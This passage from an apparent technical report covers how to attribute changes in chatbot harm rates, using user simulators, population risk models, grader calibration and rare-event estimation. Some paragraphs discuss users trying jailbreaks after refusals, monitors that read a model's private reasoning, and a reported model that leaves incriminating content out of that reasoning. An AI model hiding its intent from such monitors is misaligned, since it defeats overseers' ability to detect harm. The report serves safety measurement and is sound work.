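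The simulated customers were too easy to deal with. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% of people's messages were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. Simulators also tended to give all the details at once and to change course quietly when something went wrong, whereas a person might complain. However, the people were acting out written instructions, and real customers with their own money at stake may be even harder to deal with.

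An attribution could still be correct if the simulator made every policy look better by the same amount, but that is unlikely when policies differ in how they handle vague or impatient people. If a new policy is much better at calming angry users, a simulator that never produces an angry user will not show that improvement.

Neither study covered harmful requests, where the simulated users' politeness could matter even more. In Kireyev's data, users who kept writing after a refusal mostly repeated the request, rephrased it or tried a jailbreak. If simulated users politely accept refusals instead, the simulation will leave out these attempts and make a stricter policy look more effective than it is. Training on logs helps only where the logs contain the relevant situation. If the model starts refusing nurses who ask about drug doses under the new policy, the old logs will have few examples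 of how nurses react to being refused.

Making a simulator more realistic in some respects can make it worse in others. Zhou and colleagues used their findings to rewrite the prompt of a simulator based on GPT-5-mini, then tested it on 50 tasks. Some features of its messages became more like people's. But its success rates, which matter more for attribution, moved further from people's, with the average gap across tasks of different difficulty growing from 0.18 to 0.29.

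A simulator that does well on one task may not do well on another. HumanLM-opinion, a model trained to imitate people, nearly tied for first place in the coding comparison by Mehri and colleagues, but in the customer-service study it scored only 46.9 out of 100 for overall resemblance to people. The best simulator in that study scored 76.0, and people compared with one another scored 92.7. *Sim4IA-Bench* (2025), a collection of tests for simulated search users, also notes that the requirements for a simulator depend on its purpose.

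### Population models

The third approach leaves out the wording of conversations and models how many people attempt something, how often, and with what success. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, use such a model to estimate how much an AI assistant adds to the risk of large-scale harm. The expected damage per year is

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

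where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) is the distribution of the time people are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. Safeguards add to the time that an attempt takes, so they lower the chance of success for anyone who spends a given amount of it. Running the model with and without safeguards gives the difference they make.

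The model's inputs come from expert surveys and safety tests. Logs would be of little use because an "attempt" means that someone spends more than two weeks trying to cause a catastrophe. The model also assumes a fixed number of attempts, so it compares the same people making the same attempts with and without the safeguards and leaves out induced shifts. In the earlier example of a filter that made people try three times instead of once, a model with fixed attempts would make the same error as a replay of the old requests.

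Clymer and colleagues use the same model to simulate what would happen if the safeguards at some point stopped working completely. The simulated people begin their attempts at random times. With the example settings, the risk took three months to cross the developer's threshold, which suggests how quickly a developer would need to respond. A developer can't learn this from a production log unless the failure has already happened. The three-month figure depends on the chosen settings and on the assumption that news of the failure attracts no additional attempts.

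*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models cyberattacks using the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage. Nine security experts estimated these factors for a ransomware scenario. The simulation drew random values from one expert's estimates at a time, so the spread of its results reflected the experts' disagreement. The experts disagreed far more about the quantities (attackers, attempts and damage) than about the probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while a quantity has no upper limit.

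The researchers also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play several experts. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but some of its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now.

If a harm is common enough to appear in its traffic, a chatbot operator can count how many accounts make a certain kind of request, how often they try again and how often they succeed, and fit the population model to these counts. A model fitted only to the final harmful-output rate can match that rate perfectly without showing why it changed.

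### When several explanations fit the same rate

In the simplest population model, the harmful-output rate is the share of messages that are harmful attempts times the chance that an attempt succeeds. In the first month, 2% of messages are attempts and 1% of those succeed, which gives 20 harmful outputs per 100,000 messages. In the second month, after a policy change, the rate falls to 10 per 100,000.

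Calibration means choosing the two parameters so that their product is 10 per 100,000. One solution is that attempts stayed at 2% and the chance of success halved to 0.5%, so that the policy gets all the credit. Another is that the chance stayed at 1% and attempts halved to 1%, so that it gets none. There are infinitely many others. In this table the inputs change first, and every row fits the observed rate exactly:

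| Attempts in month 2 | Chance of success | Input part, per 100,000 | Policy part, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | −15 | +5 |
| 1% | 1% | −10 | 0 |
| 1.2% | 0.83% | −8 | −2 |
| 1.8% | 0.56% | −2 | −8 |
| 2% | 0.5% | 0 | −10 |
| 4% | 0.25% | +20 | −30 |

Modellers call this *structural non-identifiability*. A bigger sample would measure the 10 more precisely, but it wouldn't help choose between the rows. *Incorporating Additional Evidence as Prior Information to Resolve Non‐Identifiability*, a tutorial on disease models, gives a close parallel. The number of people who are ill at a given time may fit a disease that people catch and recover from quickly equally well as one with slow progression and recovery.

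*Using Approximate Bayesian Computation to Calibrate the Model Parameters*, a study of small blood vessels, points out that the problem arises from the model and the kind of data, so an analyst can look for it before fitting anything. The study also warns that the problem can cause errors in later predictions. If the operator in the example went back to the old policy, the first row of the table would predict a rate of 5 and the last row a rate of 40.

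Other kinds of data can break the tie. The operator could label a sample of the second month's messages to count the attempts, run the first month's attempts through the new policy, or keep a holdout group of users on the old policy. The expected results are:

| Why the rate halved | Attempts in 10,000 new messages | Harmful replies by the new policy to 10,000 old attempts | Rate in the holdout group, per 100,000 |
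|---|---|---|---|
| **The new policy stops more attempts** | 200 | 50 | 20 |
| **Fewer people try, for outside reasons** | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| **Fewer people try, because the new policy deters them** | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| **As many people try, but with easier requests** | 200 | 100 | 10 |

The last row shows that counting attempts isn't sufficient. An attempt's chance of success can halve because the requests changed, even if the policy is just as likely as before to answer any given request harmfully. Only the replay column separates the first explanation from all the others. To identify deterrence, the operator needs the holdout and either the replay or the attempt count. Labelling messages to count attempts takes the least effort of the three, because attempts are at least a hundred times as common as harmful outputs.

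The disease tutorial proposes using such evidence as a prior, which is a range of plausible values chosen for a parameter before fitting the model. If the estimate from a replay is that the new chance of success is between 0.4% and 0.6%, that rules out most rows of the first table. The same technique can mislead when the prior is a guess. If an analyst assumes that attempts stayed near 2%, the model will attribute nearly the whole fall to the policy, with a narrow margin of error, even though the logged rate is no evidence for that assumption.

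Realistic simulators have many more parameters, such as how many people give up after a refusal and how fast a workaround spreads. *Guidance on the use of complex systems models for economic evaluations*, written for public-health researchers, says that calibration has the same problem whenever there are too few data for the number of parameters. It adds that searching for a single best fit can make the parameters seem exactly known.

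### Testing a simulator

A simulator should first be able to predict data from a period that wasn't used to fit it. For example, an operator might fit it to January through March and compare its forecast with April. This test can detect overfitting, but it is weak if little changed in April, because repeating March's rate would also predict April well. Every row of the two-parameter table would pass, since they all predict a rate of 10 per 100,000 in a third month if nothing changes and 20 if attempts double. The simulator should therefore also be tested on intermediate quantities, such as the share of attempts, the length of conversations and how often people try again after a refusal.

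Past policy changes provide a stronger test, because the rows differ on them. The operator fits the simulator to data from before a change, uses it to predict the change's effect, and compares the prediction with the effect measured by a randomised holdout. The Bing researchers did something similar when they tried a lower ad threshold on a separate slice of traffic. One success could be luck, so the operator needs to test several changes, preferably including some that had no effect and some that resemble the change it now wants to explain. The main obstacle is that few operators will have run enough holdouts. A replay can replace a holdout for testing only how a policy responds to fixed inputs, but it can't confirm that a simulator correctly models how users react.

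Zhou and colleagues recommend checking simulated users by having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases, then reporting whether the ranking of the agents stays the same. They also advise using separate human conversations to improve a simulator and to test it. An operator concerned with harm would have to include people who get refused and compare how many of them try again.

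Even a simulator that passes these tests will usually fit the logs with many different parameter values. *Calibration methods to fit parameters within complex biological models* defines calibration as finding the whole range of acceptable values rather than a single best estimate. To attribute a change in the harmful-output rate, the operator can keep every combination of values that fits the data within their margin of error, calculate how much of the change is due to policy and how much to inputs under each combination, and publish the lowest and highest results.

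In the two-parameter example, suppose a labelled sample shows that 1.2% to 1.8% of the second month's messages were attempts. If the attempts were as difficult as before, the policy accounts for 2 to 8 of the 10-per-100,000 drop in harmful outputs. The operator can then claim that the new policy helped, but not that it was the main cause. Before the sample, the policy's possible effect ranged from an increase of 5 harmful outputs per 100,000 to a reduction of 30 or more, so the simulator could not have shown whether the policy had helped.

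## Measurement error and rare events

Production rates, replays and simulators all depend on a grader's labels. If the grader changes, or makes different mistakes with different models, the measured rate can change even when the policy and inputs stay the same. When a harm is rare, there may be too few cases to compare even if every label is correct.

### When the grader changes

A grader changes when the operator rewrites its instructions, replaces the model behind it or adopts a new definition of harm, and these changes can have a large effect on the measured harm rate. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a study of how the wording of a request affects safety, a program that searched replies for fixed strings labelled fewer than 1% of them unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones. The study used a language model as the grader instead.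 An operator that made the same switch between two months would see its measured harm rate jump even if the replies were identical.

The remedy is to store the outputs and regrade both periods with one frozen grader. Suppose the old grader flagged 20 outputs per 100,000 in the first month and the new one flags 24 in the second. Regrading the first month's outputs with the new grader gives 32. The change of grader therefore raised the rate by 12, while changes in policy and inputs together lowered it by 8. OpenAI's graders had changed since the original GPT-5 system card, so Williams and colleagues recomputed GPT-5's results on the challenging prompts before comparing them with later models.

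Freezing a grader means fixing its model version, instructions, threshold and the information it is given. A model hosted by another company may change without notice. The operator can check for this by regrading the same few hundred labelled outputs every month.

### Mistakes that depend on the policy

A frozen grader applies the same rule to every model, but it may be less accurate on some. If it recognises dangerous instructions mainly when they come as numbered steps, it will miss more of them from a new model that writes in prose, and that model would look safer than it is. If a new model repeats a user's slur before refusing, the grader may flag the refusal as hateful, which would make the model look more harmful than it is.

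Hidden reasoning can cause the same problem. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the graders for misaligned behaviour read the model's private reasoning as well as its reply. Since the label for fabricated facts depends on that reasoning, a model that invents facts just as often but leaves its doubts out of its reasoning would get a lower rate. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that detecting deceptive or strategic behaviour often requires reasoning that reveals the model's intent, and that future models may reason less legibly, skip key steps or learn to obscure their intent. This is already a concern, because OpenAI later reported that GPT-6 Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

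Williams and colleagues also tried withholding the reasoning from the graders in their WildChat replays. The average forecast error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5× to 3.1×, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is only mildly reassuring, because having no reasoning to read is different from reading misleading reasoning. Still, an operator can grade both models with and without their reasoning. If the new model looks better only when the grader can read its reasoning, the improvement may be in the written reasoning rather than the behaviour.

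Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested probes, which are classifiers that read a language model's internal activations and flag a prompt if its score passes a threshold. They set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the model without changing the probes or the threshold. In 10 of 18 comparisons, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost exactly as well as before, so a check of ranking quality would have missed this increase.

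A model update is more likely to change the false-alarm rate of a probe than that of a grader that reads text, because the update changes the activations even when the prompt is the same. But a text grader with a fixed threshold can also raise more false alarms if a new model's harmless replies score slightly higher. Shire and Kim restored the original false-alarm rate in all nine comparisons of their first phase by resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts. To do the same for a text grader, the operator would need fresh harmless replies from each model.

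### Correcting for missed cases and false alarms

If the operator knows how often the grader errs, it can correct the rate. Let s be the grader's *sensitivity*, the probability that it flags a harmful output, and f its *false-positive rate*, the probability that it flags a harmless one. If the true rate is θ, the grader reports on average

p = s · θ + f · (1 − θ).

The first term is the harmful outputs it catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for θ gives

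θ = (p − f) / (s − f).

W. J. Rogan and B. Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for language-model graders, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes it for a failure rate, as here. Suppose the sensitivity is 0.8, the grader raises 10 false alarms per 100,000 outputs, and the true rate halves:

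| Per 100,000 outputs | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True rate** | 20 | 10 | −50% |
| Harmful outputs flagged | 16 | 8 | |
| Harmless outputs flagged | 10 | 10 | |
| **Rate the grader reports** | 26 | 18 | −31% |

The correction recovers the true rates, since (26 − 10)/0.8 = 20 and (18 − 10)/0.8 = 10. The false alarms distort the ratio of the two rates but cancel in the difference, so the reported fall is 8 rather than 10 only because the grader misses a fifth of the cases.

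The operator has to estimate s and f by having people label some of the same outputs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from both this human-labelled sample and the main one. In one of its examples, about 200 human labels are enough for an interval less than 10 percentage points wide. An interval of that width is useful for a model's accuracy on a test, but it is far too wide for a harm rate of 20 per 100,000, or 0.02%.

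The false-positive rate is difficult to estimate. A grader that raises 10 false alarms per 100,000 harmless outputs will most likely raise none in a sample of 1,000. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, a sample of that size leaves the corrected rate with a standard error of about 40 per 100,000, twice the rate itself. Reducing the standard error to 2 per 100,000 would take about 390,000 human labels.

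People have far less to read if they check only the outputs that the grader flags. In two samples of 200,000 outputs, the grader in the example flags 52 and 36. Reading those 88 outputs removes the false alarms and leaves 32 and 16 real cases. This drop by half matches the true change as long as the grader misses the same share of real cases under both policies. To test that, people also have to look for missed cases, and they will find more of them among outputs flagged by a second grader that flags more readily than in a random sample.

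### Reusing one correction for two models

Because labelling is expensive, evaluators may want to estimate the grader's errors on one model and reuse those estimates for the next. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid on new data, even if bad outputs become more or less common, as long as the grader's error rates depend only on whether an output is truly good or bad. Rival methods start from the rate in the human-labelled sample and adjust it using the grader's labels, and these can become biased when the data change.

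*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested whether real graders meet that condition. It measured grader quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, where specificity is 1 − f in the notation above. A perfect grader scores 1 and one that guesses scores 0. When Gemma 4 31B graded answers to biology questions, it scored 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. On mathematics its scores were nearly equal, at 0.67 and 0.64. In the biology comparison, using the same correction for both models produced a confident estimate that ranked the less accurate model above the more accurate one.

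These graders judged whether answers were correct, and some did little better than chance. A good harm grader should do better, but smaller errors matter more when harms are rare. In the example above, suppose the new model's style doubles the false alarms from 10 to 20 per 100,000. The grader then flags 8 + 20 = 28 per 100,000, and the old correction gives (28 − 10)/0.8 = 22.5, so a true halving looks like a rise of 12.5%. Fiedler recommends comparing the quality score across models before sharing a correction, but here that score changes by only 0.0001, so the check would miss the problem. For rare harms, people have to read flagged outputs from *each* policy.

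### How many cases a comparison needs

With perfect labels, chance still limits what the operator can conclude. When cases are rare and independent, the variance of a count is about equal to the count. Rates of 20 and 10 per 100,000 in two samples of 200,000 turns mean 40 and 20 cases. The difference of 20 has a standard error of √(40 + 20), or 7.7, so it is about 2.6 standard errors from zero. The same calculation gives very different answers when the circumstances change:

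| Comparison, 200,000 turns per sample | Cases | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 against 10 per 100,000 | 40 and 20 | 2.6 |
| 20 against 15 | 40 and 30 | 1.2 |
| 20 against 10, with the imperfect grader above | 52 and 36 flagged | 1.7 |
| The same, after people remove the false alarms | 32 and 16 | 2.3 |
| 20 against 10, with four cases from each affected user | 40 and 20 | 1.3 |
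| 20 against 10, on the same prefixes, 15 of which lead to harm both times | 40 and 20 | 3.7 |

Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 20 and 15 almost a quarter of the time. The operator would need about 930,000 turns per period for that gap to reach 2.6 standard errors.

The row on users shows why turns are not independent. Someone who gets one harmful reply may ask for more, so 40 cases can come from ten people. If each person supplies four cases, the variance is the sum of the squared counts per person, 10 × 4² = 160 instead of 40, and the standard error doubles. The operator can account for this with a *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws whole users at random with replacement and recalculates the difference between the rates, thousands of times. The spread of the results is the standard error. Drawing single turns instead would make the standard error too small.

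The last row of the table shows the advantage of replaying the same prefixes under both policies. Let a be the number of prefixes that lead to harm under both policies, b the number that do so only under the old one, and c the number that do so only under the new one. The difference in harmful cases between the policies is b − c, because the a prefixes cancel, and its variance is about b + c. With two separate samples, the variance would be 2a + b + c. Here a is 15, b is 25 and c is 5, so replaying reduces the standard error from 7.7 to 5.5.

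The advantage of pairing depends on how often the same prefix leads to harm under both policies. If the 40 prefixes that led the old policy to harm do so for the new policy only 5% of the time, two overlap, and the difference is 2.7 standard errors from zero instead of 2.6 without pairing. Angell and colleagues found that many requests produce a harmful reply only once in thousands of attempts, which suggests that a small overlap is common. A small overlap may also explain why accounting for pairing hardly changed OpenAI's error bounds for GPT-5.5.

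### Looking at many categories

If an operator tracks 20 independent kinds of harm and none of their rates has changed, testing each at a 5% significance threshold will still produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. At the 10% threshold that OpenAI used in July, this rises to 88%. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 categories, a difference then has to be about 3.0 standard errors from zero instead of 2.0, and even 40 cases against 20 is no longer significant.

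This matters for the 18 policy effects calculated earlier from the rates of Williams and colleagues. If each replay again covered 200,000 independent turns, the four strongest effects, and the one for hate, are:

| Replays on the same prefixes, per 100,000 turns | Old model → new model | Standard errors from zero |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 7.3 → 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Sexual content, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 56.2 → 37.8 | 2.7 |
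| Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 14.8 → 6.2 | 2.7 |
| Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 26.1 → 14.3 | 2.6 |
| Hate, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 12.2 → 20.2 | 2.0 |

None of the 18 effects passes the corrected threshold. Chance alone would produce about one effect as strong as the rise in hate, and that rise attracted attention because hate had tripled in production, so it deserves less trust than its size suggests. However, four of the effects are at least 2.6 standard errors in size, which would very rarely happen by chance, since the expected number among 18 is about 0.2. All four are reductions, so the newer models probably did improve on some of these harms, though the data can't establish which ones.

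An operator can avoid much of this problem by naming the category it cares about before looking at the data, but it can't name kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of yet. For these, Williams and colleagues set a limit in advance on what their audit of 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations could miss. They assumed that there would be at most ten new kinds and that the audit would detect any kind with ten or more cases. A behaviour with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would appear about 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. For ten such behaviours, the chance of missing at least one is therefore at most 5%. The weak point is the assumption that the audit detects everything that appears ten times. It is supported by evidence that the method would have caught calculator hacking, but that behaviour was fairly common.

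### Harms too rare to count

If a harm never appears in 200,000 turns, its true rate could still be as high as 1.5 per 100,000 (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Two periods without a case are therefore little evidence that nothing changed. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure with a rate of one in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. They suggest sampling more heavily where failures are likely, then correcting for the bias this introduces.

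The simplest version is stratified sampling. A cheap classifier sorts prefixes by risk, the operator samples the risky ones much more densely, and each stratum counts according to its true share of traffic:

R̂ = Σ W_s · k_s / n_s,

where W_s is the stratum's share of traffic, n_s the number of prefixes replayed from it and k_s the number of harmful replies. Suppose a harm has a rate of 1 per 100,000 and the riskiest 1% of prefixes produce 90% of it. A plain sample of 200,000 contains two cases on average, and its standard error is 0.71 per 100,000. If half of the sample comes from the risky 1%, it contains about 90 cases and the standard error falls to 0.33, which would otherwise take more than 900,000 prefixes.

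Over 90% of the remaining variance comes from the low-risk stratum, where the sample usually contains no cases. A single case there would roughly double the estimate. The method is therefore limited by risky prefixes that the classifier rates as low-risk, and the worst case is a new model that fails on prefixes nobody considered risky. For attribution, both policies should answer the same stratified sample. OpenAI's challenging prompts also concentrate on likely failures, but they have no weights for converting the results into a rate for ordinary traffic.

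Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the problem in a setting where they could check the answers. They fed random text to very small models and estimated how often a particular token would come out as the model's top choice, for tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times, and more than 4 billion runs supplied the true values. They compared two approaches:

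- **Importance sampling**, applied here to inputs instead of replies, works only if the search finds inputs that actually produce the rare output.
- **Activation extrapolation** needs no such inputs. One version splits the model's final activations into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, then recombines the parts from different inputs. The 65,000 runs yield over 4 billion artificial combinations, and the estimate is the share that would produce the token.

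Both beat plain sampling, and importance sampling was usually the more accurate of the two. The recombination assumes that the two parts are independent, but the method ensures only that they are uncorrelated. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that this can bias the estimate when the activations don't follow a normal distribution. Neither approach is yet ready for use on chat traffic, where harm is a property of a whole reply and nobody can write down the distribution of users' messages. An operator can avoid the second problem by treating its log as the distribution, with every prefix equally likely. Importance sampling then amounts to stratified sampling with a separate weight for each prefix.

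Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the most dangerous requests in a small test to those in a much larger deployment. They estimate each request's probability p of producing the harm, convert it to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line through the ten highest scores:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b,

where 1/n is the share of requests that score at least ψ. Suppose the worst request in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and on a straight line it shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten. The forecast for the worst request in 10,000 is then about 0.2%, and for the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%.

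They tested this on requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. Forecasts for 90,000 requests based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. That is impressive for a warning system but too coarse for attribution, where the change is often a factor of two. In most of the tests, they used the probability of a particular harmful sentence or keyword rather than of any harmful reply. The method also assumes that test and deployment requests are of the same kind, so it can't detect a shift in inputs.

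Angell and colleagues replace those stand-ins with estimates of how likely each request is to get any harmful reply, using the importance sampling described earlier, in which an unsafe version of the model writes the replies. To limit the instability that long replies cause, they can let the unsafe version write only the first few tokens before the original model takes over, so that the remaining tokens don't affect the weight. They can also mix some of the original model's probabilities into the unsafe version's at every token, which caps each token's ratio. A search on 10% of the requests finds the settings that should give the most stable estimates.

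The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, on 20 leading questions each, and its advantage was greatest where the behaviour was rarest. The tests covered only single replies from models that don't reason before answering. To attribute a change, an operator could estimate these probabilities for both policies on the same stratified prefixes. The operator would need an unsafe version of each policy, and if an unsafe version failed to produce some type of harmful reply, the policy it was paired with would look safer than it is.

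None of these methods removes the grader's false alarms. If a harm's true rate falls from 0.1 per 100,000 to zero while the grader raises 10 false alarms per 100,000, the estimated rate will fall only from about 10.1 to 10.0, even with a perfectly efficient estimator. For very rare harms, people therefore have to read the flagged replies, starting with those weighted most heavily in the estimate.
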